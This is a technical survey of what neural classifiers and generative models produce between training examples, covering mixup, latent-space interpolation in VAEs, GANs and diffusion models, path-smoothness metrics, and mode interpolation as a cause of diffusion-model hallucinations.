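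A network with only two classes, ships and planes, can't predict a third class between two images, but how many times its prediction switches along the line between them is still informative. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that most lines had both ends far from the decision boundary and crossed it only once. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images.

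A line shows only one path through the space, so Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues mapped whole planes in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They took the plane through three CIFAR-10 images and coloured each point by the class the network predicted there. In one plane, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (another design that cuts images into patches) consistently predicted "automobile" in a region where the convolutional networks did not. Fully connected networks divided the plane into many more fragments than the other designs did.

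The researchers also measured how often two networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, agreed on points in the plane, using 500 planes with 2,500 points each. With standard training, agreement was 84% for ResNet-18, 75% for the vision transformer and 67% for MLP-Mixer. The ResNets classified about 95.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so any two of them must agree on at least 90% of those images. The random seed therefore matters more on the planes than on real images, though the effect is much smaller than for the networks trained on 0 and 1. The transformer was small and only 75% accurate, so its score may reflect poor training as much as its design. At most about a third of each map lies inside the triangle formed by the three images, and the points outside it are not strictly blends of those images.

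Wrong training labels can fragment the maps at certain network widths. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of various widths on data with 20% of the labels wrong. Very narrow and very wide networks had smooth regions, but networks just wide enough to fit the whole training set split the plane into many small pieces, even between three correctly labelled automobiles. These pieces changed from one training run to the next. The standard ResNet-18, which is more than six times as wide as the worst case, didn't have this problem.

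Novak and colleagues measured how stable a network's output is along paths between training images, not which class it predicts. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and followed closed loops through three training images, recording how strongly the class probabilities responded to small changes in the input and how often units switched on or off. By both measures, the networks were most stable near the training images. They were less stable between the images, especially when the three images showed different digits.

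Each of Novak's loops is an ellipse through three images that form the corners of a triangle. Everywhere except at the corners, the loop lies outside the triangle, so it doesn't quite follow paths between the images. Halfway from image a to image b, for example, the input is (2/3)a + (2/3)b − (1/3)c, which includes a faint negative of the third image. The result probably carries over to true blends, which are closer to the endpoints, but the experiment doesn't test them.

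The predictions vary this much only near real images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of three images before drawing the plane, the map became nearly uniform. They also proved that any network whose output varies smoothly enough must give almost the same output for nearly all images made of random pixels. Testing a classifier on random pixels therefore can't replace testing it on blends of real images.

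No one seems to have repeated the count of misses or the maps of planes in a comparable way on vision models from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore an open question how often a current classifier predicts a third class between two training images, though measuring this would take little compute.

### Training on the blends

If ordinary training leaves the network's behaviour between images unsettled, one remedy is to train it there. This is what mixup does. For two random training images xᵢ and xⱼ, with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, Zhang and colleagues create a new training example

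x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, so blending two labels divides the 1 between two classes. For example, if a truck image and a frog image are blended with λ = 0.6, a pixel with brightness 0.9 in the truck image and 0.2 in the frog becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the label becomes 60% truck and 40% frog.

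The training loss for this blend is −0.6 ln p(truck) − 0.4 ln p(frog), where p is the probability that the network assigns to each class. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the network assigns 60% to truck and 40% to frog, and it rises to 1.85 when the network assigns 99% to truck and 1% to frog. Any probability assigned to a third class leaves less for these two and raises the loss, so training directly discourages the misses that Zhang and colleagues counted.

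For each blend, the computer draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Smaller values of α make λ more likely to fall near 0 or 1, and as α approaches 0 the method approaches ordinary training. With α = 0.2, which the team used for some of its ImageNet networks, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image, so most look like a normal photograph with a faint second image over it.

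In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mixup usually improved accuracy on unblended inputs. The table gives the error rates. The speech data are recordings of spoken commands, which the team converted to spectrograms and blended like images, with α = 0.1.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
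| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 90 passes through the data | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 200 passes | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| Speech | LeNet | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| Speech | VGG-11 | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Training on blended images helped most with larger networks and longer training. ResNet-50's accuracy barely improved with 90 passes through ImageNet but rose by 1.5 percentage points with 200. The small LeNet got slightly worse. A network has to learn the blends as well as the real images, which is harder for a small one.

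Mixup helped much more when the training labels contained errors. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and tested on correctly labelled images. After ordinary training, the error was 44.6%, because the network had memorised almost all of the wrong labels. With mixup at α = 32, which makes nearly all blends close to an equal mix of two images, the error was 12.7%. Mixup protected less consistently against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. It reduced the error under a one-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but a ten-step attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

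### Which part of the recipe helps

Mixup blends both the images and the labels, and Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10. They trained each variant with two settings of weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the better setting, ordinary training had an error of 5.18% and full mixup 4.24%. Blending the images but keeping only the label of the heavier one gave 5.17%, so blending images without blending labels made almost no difference. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.23%. This fits with Salman and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network already keeps its label between two same-class images most of the time, so training on such blends would add little.

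A later variant, manifold mixup, blends labels in the same way but blends activations instead of pixels, at a layer chosen at random for each batch. This is attractive because averaging two cat images in a network's later layers may represent something more like a cat than the double exposure produced by averaging their pixels.

Zhang and colleagues had already tried blending activations at one fixed layer. The error was 4.44% and 4.56% at the two earliest positions, nearly as good as blending pixels, but between 5.15% and 5.43% at the three later positions, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that blending later in the network constrains the network less. These figures come from one network on one dataset and don't cover picking a new layer for every batch, so they aren't enough to judge how well manifold mixup works.

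### When a blend collides with real data

The damage from manifold intrusion, where a blend's label clashes with real data, depends on α. In the earlier example, 1 and 3 are in class A and 2 is in class B. Suppose the three inputs are equally common. With α = 1, blends of 1 and 3 are spread evenly from 1 to 3, so few fall close to 2. Blends of 2 with 1 or 3 are twice as dense there, and their labels are almost entirely B. The labels around 2 are therefore about two-thirds B and one-third A, and the network should still predict B, though with too little confidence. If every blend were an equal mix, blends of 1 and 3 would always land on 2, and only blends of 2 with itself would label that point B. The labels there would be two-thirds A, so the network would learn the wrong answer.

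*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives a formula for the classifier that minimises the mixup loss, and uses it to construct a dataset on which training with mixup fails to minimise the loss on the original examples. It also proves that mixup does minimise that loss under mild conditions, so it fails only when the data are arranged in an unusual way.

A mix of two photographs probably doesn't often collide with a real image of another class, because a line between two photographs rarely passes close to a third. Zhang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained only on exact averages of pairs still had very low error on the real training images, which would be impossible if such collisions were common. On ImageNet, the same kind of training significantly raised the error on real training images. The team suspects that the networks were too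 small for the task, but their experiments don't rule out collisions. Collisions should be more common in data with only a few dimensions, such as short rows of measurements.

*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) concludes that continuing to train towards the lowest possible mixup loss may also reduce accuracy on new data. That minimum is above zero, because even a perfect prediction for the truck-frog blend has a loss of 0.67. With α = 1 and ten equally common classes, the lowest possible average is about 0.45. In ordinary training, the loss can fall to zero, which happens when the network assigns every training image its correct label with certainty.

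### The dispute over calibration

Researchers disagree about whether mixup improves calibration. Some argue that it does because ordinary training pushes a network towards 100% confidence on every training image, while mixup trains it to spread probability across classes. Others argue that mixup can make the network less confident than its accuracy warrants.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary training produces a perfectly calibrated model and mixup does not. The input is either −1 or 1. At −1, a quarter of the training examples are positive, and at 1, three-quarters are. The model predicts the probability of a positive as 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))), where b and w are numbers it learns. Ordinary training finds b = 0 and w = ln 3, which gives exactly 25% and 75%. Under mixup with α = 1, the best w is slightly different, because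 the blended labels rise in a straight line from 25% to 75% as the input goes from −1 to 1, whereas the model's prediction follows a curve.

The error is tiny, however. If the two inputs are equally common, the best prediction at x = 1 under mixup is about 74.8%, which is 0.2 percentage points too low. The effect is larger when the labels are certain. If every example at 1 is positive and every example at −1 is negative, ordinary training pushes the prediction at 1 towards 100%, while mixup pushes it towards about 97%. Mixup would correct the overconfidence of a classifier that is right 97% of the time on new images it assigns to that class, but it would worsen the calibration of one that is right 99.9% of the time.

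## What do generators produce from latent codes in between?

A generator's latent code may contain from two to more than a hundred thousand numbers. When a user blends the codes of two faces, how real the new face looks depends on how closely the blended code resembles the codes used in training, and on whether the training data contained anything like a mixture of the two faces.

### How a code becomes an image

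A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder turns an image into a small cloud of possible codes, with a mean m and a standard deviation s for each number in the code. The computer draws one code from this cloud, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. In the standard loss that Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, describe, one term measures the reconstruction error and the other penalises clouds that differ from a fixed distribution called the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty for each number in the code is

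½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

This penalty is 0 when m = 0 and s = 1, but 6.3 when m = 3 and s = 0.1. It pulls the clouds of different images towards the same place and widens them until they overlap, so the decoder trains on many codes that lie between images. To create a new image, one draws a code from the prior and runs only the decoder.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator and a discriminator but no encoder. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes a GAN whose generator turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image.

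Radford and colleagues trained this generator on about three million photographs of bedrooms and then moved through its latent space between nine random codes. Every image along the way looked plausibly like a bedroom, and in one series a very large window gradually appeared in a windowless wall. They argued that sharp transitions would have indicated memorisation. A generator that had only stored its training images would presumably jump from one bedroom to the next, while a gradually growing window suggests that it has learned how bedrooms vary. This became a standard argument. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) presents smooth transitions between digits and between faces as the same kind of check, and *Realism Index* (Struski, Tabor and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers commonly use interpolation to show that a model generalises.

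Smoothness alone is weak evidence, though. A generator that had stored two images A and B could output wA + (1 − w)B, with w falling gradually from 1 to 0 along the path. The transition would be smooth, but every picture would be a copy or a fade between copies. The growing window is better evidence because the pictures in the middle are new and realistic.

### Why straight paths go wrong in the middle

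White (2016) used a GAN of Radford's design in *Sampling Generative Networks* to show that images generated near the middle of a straight line between two latent codes are often poor. He thought this happened because the blended codes are too short. If each code consists of 100 standard Gaussian numbers, its length is about 10, but the midpoint of two such codes has a length of about 7.

White proposed spherical interpolation instead. If θ is the angle between a and b, the blend is

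x = [sin(λθ) / sin θ] a + [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] b.

For perpendicular codes a and b, the midpoint is 0.71a + 0.71b instead of 0.5a + 0.5b, so it keeps the full length. In White's side-by-side examples, the weak images disappeared, but he did not measure how much the quality improved.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, found a simpler correction, which divides the straight-line blend by √(λ² + (1 − λ)²). If a and b are independent standard Gaussian codes, each number in their blend is also Gaussian with mean 0, but its variance is only λ² + (1 − λ)², so the blend is too short. The correction divides this variance by λ² + (1 − λ)², which brings it back to 1.

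The numbers within the blend are also independent of each other, so the corrected blend has exactly the same distribution as a newly sampled code. With more than two endpoints, the correction divides the blend by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, an equally weighted average of 25 codes must be multiplied by 5.

The division doesn't work directly for other distributions. Suppose each number in a code is uniform between −1 and 1. If both endpoints have 0.9 in some position, dividing their average by 0.71 gives 1.27, which is outside the range. Bodin and colleagues therefore convert each number to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, blend and correct those values, and convert back. Here, 0.9 is at the 95th percentile, where the Gaussian value is 1.64. The correction turns this into 2.33, the 99th percentile, and converting back gives 0.98.

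Long Gaussian codes are nearly perpendicular, so the corrected and spherical methods follow almost the same arc and differ mainly in how fast they move along it. At λ = 0.75, the spherical blend is 22.5 degrees from a and the corrected blend is 18.4 degrees from a, but the two coincide at the midpoint.

Bodin and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that turns a code of pure noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. They took photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and ran the model backwards to find a code for each. They formed 1,250 pairs of photographs from the same class and generated three blends per pair. The table gives the share of blends that a separate classifier assigned to the pair's class. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

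| Path | Correct class | FID | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.92% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Numerical search for codes of likely length | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| Straight, then corrected | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

Linear interpolation fails almost completely. The corrected version does only slightly better than spherical interpolation, and part of that advantage may arise because its blends stay closer to the endpoints when they are away from the midpoint.

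The classifier's output is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it can apparently recognise a dog in a picture that does not look like a photograph. In another test, Bodin and colleagues averaged the codes of 3 to 25 photographs. When they found the codes with a single backward step instead of 400, the results were double exposures that they considered clearly unusable. Yet for the numerical search, the share classified correctly rose from 44.0% to 57.7%.

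A code can have the right length and still produce a poor image. A code of d numbers that are all 1 has length √d, but neither Stable Diffusion 2.1 nor the newer Stable Diffusion 3 produced a sensible image from a constant code of about this length. Bodin and colleagues therefore recommend testing statistically whether the numbers in a code look like draws from a bell curve. Some codes found by running the model backwards reproduced their photographs well but failed this test, and blends of such codes usually failed it too. Rejecting these codes before blending avoided many of the poor images.

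#### Objections to the spherical path

An arc between two codes can be long, and Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, object that it often passes through images unrelated to either endpoint. If the endpoints are nearly opposite, a slight shift in one can also send the arc round the other side of the sphere. They tested a GAN trained on celebrity faces, using pairs of codes on opposite sides of the centre. The arcs often went through realistic faces that did not look like anything between the endpoints. The straight paths produced garbage in the middle, where the discriminator's average score over 1,000 paths fell sharply. The score stayed level along the arcs.

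Opposite codes are the hardest case for both methods. The straight line passes through the centre, where a code has length 0, and the arc is at its longest. Two random codes of 100 Gaussian numbers are typically within about 6 degrees of perpendicular, so instability is rarely a problem for random pairs. The complaint about unrelated images is more serious. Bodin and colleagues found that without a text prompt describing the picture, the images between two endpoints were realistic but not necessarily related to either.

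Kilcher and colleagues address this problem by training the generator with a prior that makes short codes common. With one setting of this prior, the length of a code is distributed like the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian number, however many numbers the code contains. The midpoint of two perpendicular codes of length 1 has a length of 0.71, which is typical because 52% of all codes are shorter. On straight paths through this latent space, the faces changed smoothly and seemed to lie between the endpoints, although the midpoints tended towards an ordinary face looking straight ahead. The method requires training a new generator, so it can't be used to blend codes in an existing one.

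### Why something has to join a cat to a dog

A second cause of failure remains whichever path is chosen. Most generators are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the code changes the image as little as one likes. An unbroken path from the code of a cat to the code of a dog therefore produces an unbroken path of images. If the training data contain cats and dogs but nothing in between, some of these images must be unlike anything in the data, because a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. The space of Gaussian codes and the sphere are both connected, so following an arc instead of a straight line doesn't avoid the problem.

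A generator with one input and one output shows what is possible. Suppose the data consist only of the values −1 and 1, and the generator is tanh(kz), where z is a standard Gaussian number. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and k sets how steep the rise is. The share of outputs between −0.9 and 0.9, which resemble neither kind of data, is

- 86% for k = 1,
- 12% for k = 10,
- 1.2% for k = 100.

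Making the generator steeper makes hybrids rarer but never eliminates them. Every path from one mode to the other still passes through all the values in between, so interpolation is much more likely than random sampling to reveal hybrids.

The argument applies only where the data have a gap. Bedrooms can have windows of almost any size, so a path from a small window to a large one can stay within the data. A generator that takes a class label as a separate input can also avoid the problem, because "cat" and "dog" are then two disconnected sets of inputs. Blending the labels as well as the codes connects the two sets again.

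#### Fast transitions in the Sphere Encoder

In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder*, Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026) present a generator whose output changes abruptly from one kind of object to another as the latent code moves between them. Its encoder maps each training image to a point on a sphere. Training adds random noise to this point, projects the result back onto the sphere, and trains the decoder to reconstruct the original image. The noise is so strong that the codes of different images have to spread out over the whole sphere to remain distinguishable. A random point on the sphere should then decode to a realistic image.

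Yue and colleagues blended four random codes from a model trained on animal faces. They report that a cheetah turned suddenly into a cat in one direction and a dog in another, without lingering in a half-cheetah, half-dog state. They consider such fast transitions essential for a reliable generator, and say that GANs tend to change slowly and often produce distorted objects. Their evidence on this point is a set of example pictures, and they don't count the hybrids.

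The pictures also took four passes through the model. In each later pass, the encoder converts the image back into a code and the decoder redraws it, which may clean up a blend. On CIFAR-10, a model that also received the class label had an FID of 18.68 after one pass and 2.72 after four, so blends from a single pass might look considerably worse.

Fast transitions can't be a reliable sign of memorisation if they are also desirable. The Sphere Encoder did memorise to some extent when it was trained for about 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10, since it sometimes produced near-copies of a training image of a bird. The copies were mirror images, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not simply copied. But they flipped half of the images at random during training, so the model was almost certainly trained on the mirrored bird too.

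### Codes that training never reached

An autoencoder's decoder trains only on codes that come from its encoder. A plain autoencoder has no penalty to spread these codes out, so large parts of its latent space may never occur in training. A VAE adds a penalty that helps, but it conflicts with reducing the reconstruction error, because when two images' distributions of codes overlap completely, a code doesn't identify which image to rebuild. Training ends in a compromise, and the distributions don't quite fill the prior.

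Yue and colleagues found that in the autoencoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion, two well-known families of image generators, random draws from the Gaussian prior did not decode to valid images, while codes close to those of real images did. This does no harm in normal use, because a separate diffusion model supplies the decoder with suitable codes. White called regions that do not decode to valid images "dead zones" and warned that following the prior would not always be enough to avoid them. A corrected blend can therefore have exactly the right Gaussian distribution and still fall in a region that the decoder never learned.

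In a GAN, the training codes come directly from the prior, so the only regions largely missing from training are those where the prior has almost no probability, such as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Struski and colleagues note that images generated from the centre may or may not be realistic, and they had to select a GAN that produced poor images there to test their method. The method starts from a straight path and adjusts it to stay short while passing through codes with a high "realism index".

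Defining this index by how probable a code is under the prior works badly for Gaussian codes. Struski and colleagues' formula gives a typical code of 100 numbers an index of about 0.5, but gives the midpoint of two such codes an index of nearly 1, the maximum. It would therefore steer the path towards the codes that White found to be weak. For the Gaussian case, they instead tested an index that scores the decoded image by its features in an image-recognition network. The index based on the prior is more useful when the prior is curved. When they trained a GAN with codes in a rough semicircle, the straight line between the two tips crossed empty space, while the adjusted path followed the curve.

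#### Molecules as a test

A person has to judge whether a generated face looks real, but software can check whether a generated molecule obeys the basic rules of chemistry. White mentions early work that represented molecules as latent codes, and remarks that evaluating operations on such codes would require specialist knowledge. Part of that knowledge is easy to automate. For example, a program can check whether each carbon atom has four bonds and each oxygen atom has two, as they normally do.

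Many molecule generators write each molecule as a string of characters. Hexane, a chain of six carbon atoms, is CCCCCC. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join up. Suppose a decoder, given a code halfway between these two, takes the first 1 from cyclohexane but stops after six characters, as hexane does. The result, C1CCCC, opens a ring and never closes it, so it doesn't represent a molecule and the software will reject it.

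Errors like this add up over a long string. If each of 40 characters has a 2% chance of breaking the molecule, and the errors are independent, 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, of the strings will be valid. Developers can prevent such errors by letting the decoder choose only characters that keep the string valid, or by having it assemble molecules from valid fragments. The share of valid molecules therefore depends as much on the decoder's rules as on the latent space. It also depends on where the codes come from. Codes near a known molecule are easier to decode than random draws from the prior, and the difficulty of decoding a blend may be anywhere between the two.

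Validity is only a minimum requirement, since a decoder that turned every code into methane would score 100% on validity. A test of interpolation also needs to check that the intermediate molecules have something in common with the endpoints, for example by comparing their structures or solubility.

### Training the decoder on its own blends

Berthelot and colleagues devised a test in which the correct output is known for every point between two inputs. Each image shows a single line, 16 pixels long, running from the centre at some angle. Halfway between a line at 40 degrees and a line at 100 degrees, the correct output is a line at 70 degrees. They scored each autoencoder on how far its interpolated images were from real images of lines, and on how evenly the angle changed along the shortest route between the two original angles. A perfect score on either measure is zero.

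The autoencoders failed in different ways. The plain one often produced unrealistic images in the middle. One trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the code, tended to repeat the first line and then jump to the second. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy copies, often faded from one line into the other, as pixel averaging does. The VAE's blends looked like real lines, but the angle did not change smoothly or take the shortest route. So a model can produce realistic blends without interpolating sensibly, even when the correct answer is just an angle.

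Their remedy adds a third network, the critic, which looks at a decoded blend and estimates its mixing weight. Write x̂(λ) for the image decoded from the blend λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 0.5 so that b always has at least half the weight. The critic learns to minimise

(critic(x̂(λ)) − λ)²,

plus a second term that teaches it to output 0 for images that are not blends. The autoencoder minimises its usual reconstruction error plus

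w · critic(x̂(λ))²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder can lower this penalty only by producing blends that the critic mistakes for unblended images. If a blend at λ = 0.4 is an obvious double exposure, the critic can output 0.4, and the penalty is 0.16w. If the blend looks like an ordinary reconstruction, the critic has nothing to go on and its output should fall towards 0.

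Berthelot and colleagues report that this greatly improved interpolation on the lines. The critic checks only for realism, so a decoder could satisfy it by jumping abruptly from one endpoint to the other. In practice the transitions were also smooth, but the loss doesn't guarantee this for more complicated images. Like mixup, the method works by including blends in training.

### Measuring how smooth a path is

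Perceptual path length, a measure introduced with the StyleGAN face generators, puts a number on smoothness without needing a correct answer. One draws two random codes and a random position λ on the path between them, and generates the images at λ and at λ + ε, where ε is a tiny step such as 0.0001. A separate image-recognition network supplies a distance D between the two images, based on the squared difference between their features. The score is the average over many draws of

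D(image at λ, image at λ + ε) / ε².

A lower perceptual path length means a smoother path. Suppose the features change by a total of 1 along a path. If the change is even, the score is 1. If it all happens within a tenth of the path, the rate there is 10 and its square is 100, so the score, which is the average over the whole path, is 10. The metric therefore penalises the fast transitions that Yue and colleagues want. A generator that always produces the same image also gets a perfect score of 0, so the metric is useful only together with a measure of realism and variety.

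Researchers often print a few attractive interpolation paths without measuring them. Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, explain that these can mislead because a generator stretches some parts of its latent space more than others. A straight path may be close to the shortest route between two images in one part of the space and much longer than the shortest route in another. They measured a path's length by adding up the changes in the output along it, then searched for a shorter curve between the same endpoints.

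They tried this on a VAE with a two-number code, trained on four kinds of handwritten digit. From each of 1,000 random codes, they took a straight step in the direction that changed the output fastest. The curves they found were on average 10.2% shorter than the straight steps, though the reduction varied widely across the latent space. The average reduction is probably smaller for ordinary paths, because they chose the worst direction at each code. The search also doesn't guarantee finding the shortest curve, so the largest reductions could be greater than those measured.

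The shortest curve also depends on how one measures change. When Michelis and Becker measured change by a digit classifier's output instead of pixels, the shortest curve skipped several digits that the straight path passed through.

A comparison between two generators can mislead in the same way. Michelis and Becker encoded 20 pairs of digits with two VAEs, one with 16 times as many parameters as the other. For the same pair, the straight path could be nearly ideal in one model and far from ideal in the other, so anyone choosing the examples by hand could make either model look better. They suggest comparing only pairs for which the possible improvement is similar in both models. This prevents unfair comparisons but discards the pairs on which the models differ most. Averaging over a large random sample of pairs avoids this, and takes very little compute for a model this small.

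## Why do diffusion models produce samples between kinds of training data?

A diffusion model can produce an image between two kinds of training image even when nobody has tried to blend them. Its starting noise is an ordinary draw from the distribution the model was built for, whereas the generators in the previous section performed poorly when a user gave them an unusual latent code. The unfamiliar inputs arise later, as the model removes the noise, because a half-finished image can fall in the gap between two modes of the data, where the network has had almost no training.

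### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to training images and have the network predict the noise. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise to remove, subtracts a little of it, and repeats the last two steps up to about 1,000 times. Subtracting all of the estimated noise at any step gives the network's current prediction of the finished image.

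Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points in the direction where probability rises fastest. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best possible noise prediction is −σ times the score of the noisy data, so removing noise moves the image towards more probable ones.

The score is easy to calculate when the data are single numbers. Suppose there are two equally common Gaussian modes, at 1 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.05. Measure x from the midpoint, 1.5, and write a = 0.5 for the distance to each mode and s = 0.05. The density is then proportional to

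e^(−(x − a)²/2s²) + e^(−(x + a)²/2s²),

and differentiating its logarithm gives

score = (a·tanh(ax/s²) − x)/s².

The tanh term is close to −1 to the left of the midpoint and close to 1 to the right, so the score points towards the nearer mode. The switch happens over a width of about s²/a = 0.005, in a gap 1 unit wide. The score goes from −150 at x = −0.005 to 150 at x = 0.005.

Adding noise makes the switch more gradual, because s² becomes s² + σ². At σ = 0.5 the width is about 0.5 and the two modes have merged into a single hump. The network must therefore learn a curve that starts gentle and becomes very steep in the last steps.

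Training does little to make the network fit the steep part accurately. At σ = 0.05, the noisy values around each mode have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the midpoint is seven standard deviations from both modes and practically no training input falls near it. If the network learns a gentle curve across the gap instead, its training loss barely increases.

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyses what happens when a sampler follows a flattened version of the exact score. The simplest training set in the paper is the two points −1 and 1. In the last steps, the exact score sends every positive number to 1 and every negative number to −1. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a flattened score, which pushes outwards only weakly in a central region. Let δ be the distance from the edge of this region to the nearest training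 point when the sampler starts using the flattened score. The sampler then stretches the region to fill the whole gap between −1 and 1, moving each number x inside it to x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5, for example, 0.1 ends up at 0.2 and 0.4 at 0.8, while anything above 0.5 still goes to 1.

Some samples would land in the gap even if the model had learned the score exactly. A sampler that adds no fresh randomness is a continuous function of its starting noise, so the connectedness argument applies to it too. But in the example with modes at 1 and 2, only about one sample in a billion would be more than six standard deviations from both modes. Such samples are far more common when the learned score is smoother than the true one.

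### Evidence from dots, shapes and hands

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named this effect mode interpolation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They call a generated sample a hallucination if it is out-of-distribution.

Aithal and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three Gaussian modes at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05, and drew 100 million samples from it. A perfect model would probably have produced no samples more than six standard deviations from every mode, but this model scattered a small fraction of its samples across the gaps between modes. More training data and more denoising steps each reduced the number of these samples. When they moved the third mode from 3 to 4, the wider gap contained far fewer samples than the one between 1 and 2.

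In a two-dimensional test with 25 modes in a square grid, the stray samples lay between neighbouring modes. When the grid was rotated 45 degrees, modes on the same horizontal line were diagonal neighbours, which are farther apart, and no samples appeared between them.

The best evidence for this explanation is a control run. The researchers had chosen the distribution themselves, so they could calculate its true score and use that for sampling instead of the network's estimate. The in-between samples disappeared, which means the network's estimate must have caused them, at least for these simple data.

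In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the learned score smoother by training networks on three one-dimensional modes with either a stronger penalty on large weights or less data. Both changes put more samples in the gaps between modes.

They also offer a proof, but it shows less than they claim. At a distance d from the data, they prove that the model's density is at least

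C·exp(−Sd − Ld²/2),

where C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S limits the size of the score and L limits how fast it changes. A smooth score has a small L, so some probability must leak into the gap. A larger L lowers this minimum, but the actual density can still be well above it. The proof therefore doesn't show that a steeper score reduces the leak.

#### Two squares in one picture

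Results on images are harder to interpret. Aithal and colleagues made black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability 0.5. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

Averaging the pixels of two valid pictures would produce half-bright shapes, not two complete squares. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place inside the network rather than among the pixels. They recorded activations from the network's narrowest layer and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data. Pictures with two squares appeared between two groups of valid pictures. They consider this concrete confirmation, but t-SNE can distort the arrangement of groups, so a point between two groups on the map isn't necessarily between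 them in the network.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. Some generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. These errors can't be explained by hands being small or partly hidden, as they usually are in training photographs. But the researchers connected the extra fingers to mode interpolation mainly by analogy with the extra squares, and did not show that a six-fingered hand lies between two modes.

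Later results suggest that smoothing only partly explains faulty hands. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that increasing sampling steps from 25 to 100 often fails to reduce counting errors in hands, although it does reduce them on simpler synthetic data. If hands went wrong for the same reason as the Gaussian samples, more steps should have helped. Bhosale and colleagues found that errors in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in the rate of faulty hands, leaving more than half unexplained.

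### A detector based on changing predictions

In the gap between modes, a small change in the half-finished sample can change which mode the network predicts. Aithal and colleagues therefore expected the predicted final image to keep changing for faulty samples and to settle down for sound ones. Their detector measures the variance of these predictions over a chosen range of steps:

average over the steps of (prediction at that step − mean prediction)².

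For images, this is calculated from the pixel values. Anything above a threshold is rejected.

| Data | Faulty samples removed | Sound samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The range of steps matters. For the Gaussians, the researchers used the last 15 or 20 steps. The shapes settle much earlier, so for them the researchers used a range of 150 steps in the first third of the process.

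The result for hands is much weaker and rests on only 130 images that the researchers labelled manually, including 88 with five fingers and 40 with missing or extra ones. The detector would remove 80% of the faulty images, or 32 of the 40, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%. It would also discard about 17 images of sound hands. Of the roughly 79 images left, about 8, or 10%, would be faulty. For the shapes, where only 5% of the images were faulty initially, the same calculation gives about 0.3% faulty images after filtering.

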